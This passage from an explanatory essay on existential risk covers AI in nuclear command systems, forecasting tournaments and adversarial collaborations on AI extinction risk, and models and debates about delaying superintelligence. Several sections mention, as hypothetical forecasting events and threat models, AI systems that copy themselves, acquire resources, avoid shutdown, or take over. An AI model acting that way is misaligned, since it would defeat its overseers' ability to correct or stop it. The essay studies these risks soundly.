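Nobody can test such a system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there haven't been any. Designers have to use simulations instead, and the system could fail in a crisis unlike the ones they simulated.

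Outsiders can't easily tell how far governments have gone in building AI into their nuclear command systems. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether the United States or China would make a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, an essential part of these systems by 2028. The question covered uses such as choosing targets, planning missile paths and cleaning up signals, and counted only cases that became public by 2038. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

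Those figures understate how likely the forecasters thought it was, because they also depend on the public finding out. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of doing it and a 35% chance of the public finding out, which multiply to 21%. The same forecaster gave China 70% and 15%, which multiply to about 10%, so China has the lower forecast even though the forecaster thought it more likely to do it. The forecasts also date from before ChatGPT, and interest in military AI has grown a great deal since.

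Using AI to clean up a radar signal is very different from letting it recommend a launch. The forecasters expected limited uses first, alongside older systems that could check the results. AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of the command system, for example by helping one country find another's hidden submarines. The second country might then feel pressure to fire first, before it lost them.

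### AI for defence

The same abilities can also help people protect themselves. In an epidemic, AI may help most by detecting the outbreak earlier. If cases double every five days, noticing the outbreak ten days sooner means a quarter as many cases when the response begins, and 20 days sooner means a sixteenth. AI could help find unfamiliar pathogens among the mass of harmless genetic material in waste water. This works only if someone collects the samples and governments act on the warning.

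AI could also speed up vaccine design. The UK AI Security Institute reports that some design work in biology that used to take specialists weeks might now take days. But if design takes one month of a year-long programme, making it instantaneous still leaves 11 months of testing, manufacturing and distribution. AI might shorten some of those stages too, for example by planning better trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether the vaccine was safe, and billions of people would still have to receive it.

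AI's progress in computer security has been easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which normally requires more than ten years' experience. Defenders can use these skills to find weaknesses in power grids, laboratories or military systems. They can examine their own systems before an attacker does, but they also have to repair every weakness they find.

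Righetti's model gives a rough idea of how good biological defences would have to be. With the inputs in the table, AI raises the yearly risk from lone attackers about eightfold. To cancel that increase without stopping anyone from trying, defences would have to cut the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic from 20% to about 2.5%. That would be hard to achieve with detection and medicine alone. A smaller cut would be enough if DNA screening and safeguards on AI stopped most attackers earlier. The same detection and medicine would also protect people from laboratory accidents and natural diseases.

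## Studies of why informed people disagree

The 2022 tournament gave cash prizes for persuasive arguments, but AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 after four months of debate. According to figures Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris, the experts put the risk at 6% in their private first forecasts and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Their final estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

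Nearly all of this movement came from the experts, and the superforecasters' arguments may not have caused it. Karger thinks news at the time could have reassured the experts by showing that more people were paying attention to AI safety. Many experts also dropped out, which makes the change harder to interpret.

### Why the 2022 participants barely moved

People who weigh evidence well and respect each other should move closer when they disagree, because each person's forecast is evidence for the other. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially about distant dates, where a wrong forecast would never embarrass them. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were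 about the long run.

Extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation, though, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, so the explanation doesn't show which side was wrong.

Karger also thought the format might have been at fault. Participants argued on an online platform, and nobody steered them towards the source of their disagreement. Sometimes a participant revised their forecast after another pointed out a fact they had forgotten. In other exchanges, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one random philosopher's beliefs, and they got no further. McCluskey, the superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, later admitted having mostly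 forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and being unprepared to argue with them.

Astral Codex Ten suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months split among many questions was too little time to absorb them.

### Pairing sceptics with people who worry

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found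 them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

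Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition, which was narrower than Ord's, covered extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below \$1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI dictatorship over billions of people wouldn't count unless it also met the economic criterion.

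| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, not because of anything a sceptic had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation.

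Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched the arguments the other side gave. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die by 2100. The concerned participants knew this argument, and one of them reversed it, saying that many things would have to go right for people to survive.

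Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, which seems right. They chose participants who disagreed strongly and so may have been harder to persuade than most people. Being able to repeat an argument is also a fairly low standard for understanding it.

Scholars in other fields don't easily persuade one another either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had collaborated with their opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, and 24% said that nobody's had. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory had changed a little and neither had won. Those researchers could run studies together, but no experiment can test a forecast about the year 2100.

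### Questions that would change their minds

The project's main aim was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. They also considered suggestions from a related project, in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of another four.

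If $U$ is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and $C$ is the event in the question, a consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1-P(C))\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if this happened, so she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. A good crux is a question that has a reasonable chance of being answered either way and whose answer would change the forecast a lot. By this measure, Alice's question would be about as good as the concerned group's better ones.

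The table shows group medians for some of the most informative questions. The last two columns give the risk of AI catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk, concerned | Risk, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
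| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technology able to cause extinction gets closer | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The question about what evaluators such as METR would find was one of the most useful for narrowing the disagreement between the groups. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If they didn't, several years of progress without them would somewhat reassure the concerned participants. Either way, the groups' medians would still be at least 22 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 points by about 5% on average, to about 21.5.

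That result is less damning than it sounds, because the formula limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The participants also considered each question separately, and several surprising answers together might change their estimates much more.

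The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Each group would also learn a lot from seeing people it trusted change their minds. This is reasonable if those people would change only in response to new evidence, but it could leave everyone waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

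Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether American economic growth averaged more than 4% until 2030, or whether AI wrote academic review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself.

Some of the answers also look unstable. In forecasts that took ten minutes, the concerned group's median rose to 37% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly disasters. When participants spent longer on a more carefully worded version, the median fell to 17%, perhaps because they expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting. The new wording may also have mattered.

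### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

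This question changed both the period and the kinds of harm, so the answers alone can't show which change brought the groups together. A little more evidence comes from another question, on which the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The groups therefore remain far apart when the question includes disasters with many survivors but keeps the 2100 deadline.

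Different expectations about timing probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The participants also estimated when AI would have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would need much better physical abilities to gain that much power, or that many less common tasks would still require people.

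These dates reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

Few AI researchers have spent 80 hours studying arguments about extinction, so unfamiliarity might explain more of their scepticism. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had worked in machine learning or studied it at graduate level. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About a tenth of the people invited took part, and those already interested in the subject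 may have been more willing to reply.

Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements from earlier interviews with AI researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters overlapped a good deal. Before doing any reading for the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

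Many of these experts didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people). Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

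Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but the correlation doesn't show which causes which, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. People's jobs could also explain both their familiarity and their worry. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who need these terms for their work and were by far the most worried. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks were overstated, they averaged 1.57 and the academics averaged 3.27. Because the correlation is so weak, even this small group could account for much of it.

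The survey also included a small experiment that could have shown whether reading warnings changes people's opinions. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Bill Joy's essay. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The adversarial collaboration provides better evidence that learning the arguments often isn't enough to persuade people, though most of its sceptics were forecasters, not machine learning researchers.

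### Which reasons are special to AI

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how fast AI will progress. The tournament's two groups differed less on this than their risk estimates suggest. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed much more about what would follow. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts gave a 25% chance of the world economy growing more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. People also disagree, though less sharply, about what amateurs will be able to do in biology later this century. There is hardly any such dispute about nuclear war, because the weapons already exist.

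The strength of defences is a factual question for all three threats. Optimists about AI expect regulation and technical fixes to work, much as others rely on vaccines against pandemics or on deterrence against nuclear war. But estimating the danger from AI, unlike that from a warhead or a virus, also raises the question of whether it might have aims of its own. This question divides Field's two clusters.

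Other disagreements are about method. The tournament's two groups agreed about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which have useful historical rates. Without such rates, some people extrapolate from the nearest record and others reason about causes. Thorstad and Ord disagree about engineered pandemics partly for this reason, and nuclear war researchers have similar arguments. The problem is worse for AI because it is unclear which record is nearest. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier technologies will expect slow change and time to adapt, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species will expect something much worse.

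People also use small probabilities differently, whatever the threat. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%. The institute's surveys of the public showed that answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers listed the probabilities of some rare events for comparison, several people chose the lowest number on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely", so some apparent disagreements about risk may be about how to express it.

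Estimates for every threat also depend on who is asked. Worried people may be more likely to become specialists, but Karger said that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join the tournament. Three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

Some people may be pessimistic about everything, which would raise their estimates for all three threats. Karger also suggested that people who worry about several threats may expect AI to make biological and nuclear risks worse. If so, some of the disagreement about those two risks would stem from disagreement about AI.

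The tournament's specialists and superforecasters differed by about the same ratio on extinction from nuclear weapons as on extinction from AI. They differed far more on engineered pathogens, by a factor of a hundred. In percentage points, the gap was largest for AI because both groups gave it higher probabilities.

People who disagree about probabilities may still agree about what to do. Karger suspects that both groups would support many of the same policies, and one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought people should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. This is plausible for modest precautions such as testing models before release, but much less so for giving up advanced AI altogether, because someone who expects large benefits from it might accept a 1% risk but not a 25% one.

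## Whether humanity would be safer without advanced AI

A world that gave up advanced AI would also give up whatever protection it offers against other threats, and could be more dangerous as a result. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a rough estimate of this danger in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate about whether companies should pause AI development. He had previously put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But if people never got AI, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that within 100 years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela".

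Alexander thinks that without advanced AI, humanity would most likely destroy itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expects trends such as economic stagnation, more authoritarian government and falling birth rates to make the world poorer and its institutions worse. He doesn't usually worry much about these trends, because he expects new technology to change everything before they reach a crisis. A permanent ban on AI would remove most of that hope.

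The 20% covers only the destruction of the world, while the 50% also includes severe decline, which people could survive and perhaps reverse. Alexander doesn't say how much of the 50% is for each outcome. AI would be the greater danger to survival if extinction or permanent collapse accounted for 10 of the 50 points, but the lesser one if they accounted for 40.

Some of the sharpest objections were to the prediction of decline. One reader went through the articles Alexander had linked to and concluded that they came nowhere near supporting it. One was about slower growth, not collapse, and in another Alexander had argued that world population would still be growing slightly in 2100. The reader added that growth had continued for 200 years, even under governments that tolerated little dissent. Another reader found the passage very alarming and far more pessimistic than their own view, but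 thought it important to find out whether it was true.

Matthew Barnett replied that Alexander took seriously a future of rising totalitarianism and decay but doubted governments would ever enforce a worldwide ban on AI, though the two scenarios seemed to Barnett about equally extreme. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, also replied. She thought Alexander had treated AI development too much as the default and should consider what happens if alignment is impossible. In that case, waiting wouldn't make AI safer, and the only choice would be between a dangerous AI and a world without one.

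The biological part of the claim is easier to defend, but the number is still very high. If synthetic biology accounts for at least half of the 50%, Alexander's estimate for it is more than seven times Ord's 1 in 30, which Thorstad and others already consider far too high. Ord's total for everything except AI is only about 7%. He and Alexander differ much less about AI itself, since Ord's estimates imply roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. Nearly all of their disagreement about giving up AI is therefore about how dangerous the world would be without it.

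Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of decline. He therefore didn't conclude that companies should hurry, and saw the practical question as when to build AI.

### Dangers that accumulate and dangers people meet once

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as those from asteroids and nuclear arsenals, accumulate for as long as people remain exposed to them. Step risks, such as the risk from the transition to advanced AI, come from a single dangerous event. Delaying the event doesn't add to the risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

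Stephen McAleese used this distinction in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) to ask whether delaying AI would make humanity safer. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the state risks, he used Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which total about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, people could wait 1,000 years without much state risk building up.

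However, that total leaves out most of Ord's non-AI risk. McAleese counts engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and unforeseen technologies as further step risks, and they add up to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. This is a reason to want AI first. If an aligned superintelligence arrived before the other technologies, it might guide people safely past them, whereas in the opposite order people would have to survive each of them and then AI as well. But hurrying AI leaves less time to make it safe. McAleese would prefer to change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies.

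Engineered pandemics probably don't belong among the step risks. Once people know how to build a lethal pathogen, somebody could use that knowledge in any later year, so the danger accumulates. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk comes to about 0.09% a year. This is far below the reduction in risk of one percentage point a year that McAleese expected from alignment research, so his case for a modest delay holds up. A delay of 1,000 years would be far too dangerous, because at that rate the chance of a catastrophe during the delay would be about 58%.

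### A model of delay

The trade-off fits into a short formula. The version here has the same structure as a 2021 model by Binder, one of several that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites. Suppose people put off superhuman AI for $t$ years. They first have to survive the wait, with a background risk of $h$ a year, and then the arrival of AI, with a transition risk of $p(t)$. Their chance of surviving both is

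$$S(t) = e^{-ht}\,(1-p(t)), \qquad p(t) = p_0\,e^{-kt}$$

where $p_0$ is the transition risk if AI arrived today and $k$ is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it.

Waiting a little longer lowers the transition risk at a rate of $kp$ a year. Relative to the current chance of a safe arrival, $1-p$, that is a gain of $kp/(1-p)$, and the cost is $h$. Delay therefore helps as long as

$$\frac{k\,p}{1-p} > h$$

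which means until the transition risk has fallen to $h/(h+k)$.

Suppose safety work reduces the transition risk by a twentieth each year. Alexander's 50% over a century is equivalent to a background risk of about 0.69% a year, if all of it counts as failing to survive. Waiting then helps until the transition risk falls from 20% to about 12%, which takes about 10 years. Ord's remainder is equivalent to about 0.077% a year, so waiting helps until the transition risk falls from 10% to about 1.5%, which takes about 38 years.

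| Length of delay | Chance of survival, Alexander's figures | Chance of survival, Ord's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 82.0% | 93.2% |
| 20 years | 80.6% | 94.8% |
| 38 years | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| 50 years | 69.5% | 95.4% |
| 100 years | 49.9% | 92.5% |

On Alexander's figures, the best delay improves humanity's chances by only two percentage points, and any delay of more than about 22 years is worse than none. He guessed that even drastic limits on computing power could push advanced AI back only from about 2040 to 2070. That 30-year delay would leave humanity's chances at about 78%, slightly worse than with no delay. On Ord's figures, a long delay adds nearly six points, and one a decade longer or shorter than the best length does almost as well.

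Ord's column probably understates the case for waiting. It uses a risk of 1 in 10, but the calculation should use the risk if advanced AI does arrive, which Ord puts at 1 in 5. That raises the best delay from 38 years to about 52.

A low estimate of the danger from AI isn't necessarily a reason to hurry. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if powerful AI arrived by 2070, and their figures imply about a 0.6% chance of extinction from all other causes by 2100. With the same rate of safety progress, the best delay is about 37 years, almost the same as with Ord's much higher estimates, because it depends largely on how the two risks compare. The benefit of waiting is much smaller, though. The chance of survival rises only from 99% to about 99.5%, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases might reasonably think that gain doesn't justify a 37-year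 delay.

### What the model takes for granted

The formula assumes that an AI which arrives safely ends all background risk, that delay makes AI safer at a steady rate, and that background risk is the same every year.

The first assumption is the most favorable to AI. An aligned AI might not be able to stop every war or pathogen, especially if people still made the important decisions. If it removed only half of the background risk, each year of delay would sacrifice half as much protection, and the delay that gives the best chance of surviving the century would rise from 10 years to about 23 on Alexander's figures. If AI removed none of the background risk, delay would not reduce the chance of survival.

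Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so the 5% is only an illustration. On Alexander's figures, no delay helps if the rate is below about 2.8% a year. Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether alignment researchers could make progress during a pause without more advanced models to experiment on. Alexander reported that the few researchers he had spoken to still had plenty to study in GPT-4. Some also worried that faster chips and better algorithms would accumulate during a pause, so that AI would improve in one dangerous jump when the pause ended. In the model, such a jump would cancel some or all of the progress made by waiting.

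The answer also depends on how much of his 50% Alexander meant for extinction or permanent collapse. If it was only a fifth, the background risk would fall to about 0.1% a year and the best delay would rise from 10 years to about 45. For the question of survival, that share matters a good deal more than the objections to his prediction of decline.

Background risk is unlikely to stay constant. Ord expects much of the danger this century to come from technologies that don't exist yet, so waiting may become more dangerous. But the risk could also fall. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, who argued that the world may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. On that view, faster economic growth could make people safer in the long run, even if it raised the risk at first.

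If background risk stays constant, extinction is eventually certain, however small the risk is. In the model, building AI is therefore always the better choice at some point, no matter how dangerous AI is. This conclusion depends entirely on assuming that people could never make themselves safe by other means. If respirators, clean air and arms control could bring background risk close to zero, giving up advanced AI for good might be the safest course.

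Humanity as a whole also doesn't choose when to build AI. By the same formula, a government that believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its rivals would build AI once the transition risk fell below about 17%. On Ord's figures, humanity should wait until that risk falls to about 1.5%. Safety research could therefore backfire. Cutting the risk from 20% to 15% might persuade such a government to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited.

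### Whether AI would make biology more dangerous first

People often argue for building AI because they hope it will deal with the other threats. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, for example, describes many of these threats as immensely complex problems that civilisation hasn't addressed. But AI would have to become very capable before it could remove them, and it might make them worse in the meantime.

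*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody today knows enough to build a disease that kills everyone, but that people probably will within 100 years. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, they will probably know enough by 2036. Safeguards that stop AI from helping with weapons wouldn't prevent this, because general progress in biology would still bring the knowledge closer.

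On this view, AI could advance biology without adding to the danger only if it controlled nearly all science, and people would then have lost control of their future. If AI that speeds up biology were quickly followed by AI that can prevent any attack, the period of biological danger would be short. That would also leave very little time to solve alignment, so the risk of an AI takeover would be highest in the scenario where the biological risk was lowest.

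The argument that AI would bring danger sooner is good, but the argument that it would increase the total risk is weaker. Even according to the post, the risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than the risk in 2126 without it. If people would gain the same dangerous knowledge either way, AI mainly makes the discoveries come sooner and closer together. That is still harmful, because governments would have less time to respond to each one.

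One reader replied that the post assumes AI speeds up biology but not the work of keeping biology safe. The reader gave the example of computer security, where defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model can repair the weaknesses it finds. Another reader thought defenders had the advantage in computer security, but that nobody knew whether this was true in biology, where they might have to protect the whole living world from something like mirror bacteria. A third pointed out that people could also direct AI towards defence, rather than only speed it up or slow it down, which wouldn't remove the danger but might give them a lot more time.

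In the model, greater danger during the wait shortens the best delay. If background risk doubled because AI had already made pathogens easier to build, the best delay would fall from 38 years to about 24 on Ord's figures, and from 10 years to none on Alexander's. Bostrom makes a similar point about nearly superhuman AI, which might spread biological weapons, enable swarms of armed drones or provoke a major war while people waited to launch the finished system.

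If the extra danger comes after the launch instead, while AI is speeding up science but can't yet protect everyone, it counts against building AI at all. It would lower the chance of survival whatever the launch date, and it would be a reason to wait if people used the time to prepare for it.

The level of AI at which a pause happens therefore matters a great deal. An early pause keeps biological research slower and background risk lower, while a late one lets researchers test the system they are worried about, which may speed up safety work. If background risk and the pace of safety work both doubled, people would reach the same transition risk in half the time, with the same overall chance of survival. A late pause is better only if being close to the finished system speeds up safety work by a larger factor than it raises background risk.

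### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom spent much of his career arguing that reducing existential risk should be a priority, so many readers were surprised in 2026 when he published a paper mostly in favour of building superintelligence fairly soon. In it he considers what would be best for people who are already alive, and leaves the separate problem of minimising existential risk for future work.

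Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, and that nearly everyone alive will be dead within several decades unless something changes. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long.

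The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, Bostrom calculates, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance $x$ that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

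The average number of years people would live can't show whether humanity would be safer. Launching an AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone looks worthwhile by this measure, because a 10% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 140 years.

The paper then allows for delay. In the notation used above, with ordinary death rates of $m_0 = 1/40$ a year before AI and $m_1 = 1/1400$ afterwards, the best launch date is

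$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately if this comes out negative. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
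| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, there is soon little left to gain, and if it hardly improves at all, there is no point in waiting.

If safety improves at 5% a year, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula whenever the starting risk is below about 32%. This includes Alexander's 20% and Ord's 10%, for which the survival model gave delays of about 10 and 38 years. The results differ mostly because the survival model includes only the risk of catastrophe while waiting, which is 0.077% a year on Ord's figures, whereas Bostrom includes all deaths, at 2.5% a year, a rate more than 30 times as high.

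Bostrom tested how changing his assumptions affects the best time to launch. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay favours more caution. If the risk is 50% and never falls, this discount changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. If life after AI is also twice as good, launching at once becomes the best choice again. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, since most people could then expect to live through it. Because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, the best launch date for them is generally earlier than for the young and comfortable.

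Bostrom considers a two-stage version of the model more realistic. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself, and then to slow down. He advises developers to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks they should base the length of the pause on the results of safety tests instead of fixing a date in advance.

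Much of the paper is about how pauses could go wrong. A pause might come too early, so that people lose patience before it would have helped. It might drive development into secret military programmes, or to the countries least willing to cooperate. A temporary ban might become permanent. These worries are reasonable whatever one thinks of the life-expectancy calculations. Such problems would also shorten the best delay in the survival model, since a badly run pause adds less safety per year.

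### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!* he objects first that it considers only people alive today. Bostrom says he adopts this perspective only for analysis, but Häggström thinks that isn't enough, because researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first and the companion paper on existential risk may never appear. He fears that politicians or the heads of AI companies will take the results as advice.

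Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. Many people care what happens after they die. He guesses that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. People do accept comparable risks in surgery, but surgery doesn't also endanger their children and everyone else.

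Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar points. Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now if they had. This seems a serious problem with using the calculation alone to decide policy.

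Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the perspective as the whole truth about what to do, but that it might be part of a more complex view. He added that people who want a later launch for their children's sake may also want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument applies to concern for people who are already alive, but parents and children usually also care about grandchildren who haven't been born, whom the calculation leaves out.

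How much people care about humanity's distant future is uncertain. One commenter cited a survey in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. The critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Even modest concern could matter, because a single decision would affect everyone who might ever live.

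Häggström's remaining objection is that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, but when a commenter said he had left the patient out of the decision, he replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice whoever ought to make it. That is true, but much of the surgery comparison's appeal comes from patients deciding for themselves. A long delay would also harm people without their consent, because some would die waiting for a cure, although it would leave later generations free to decide differently.
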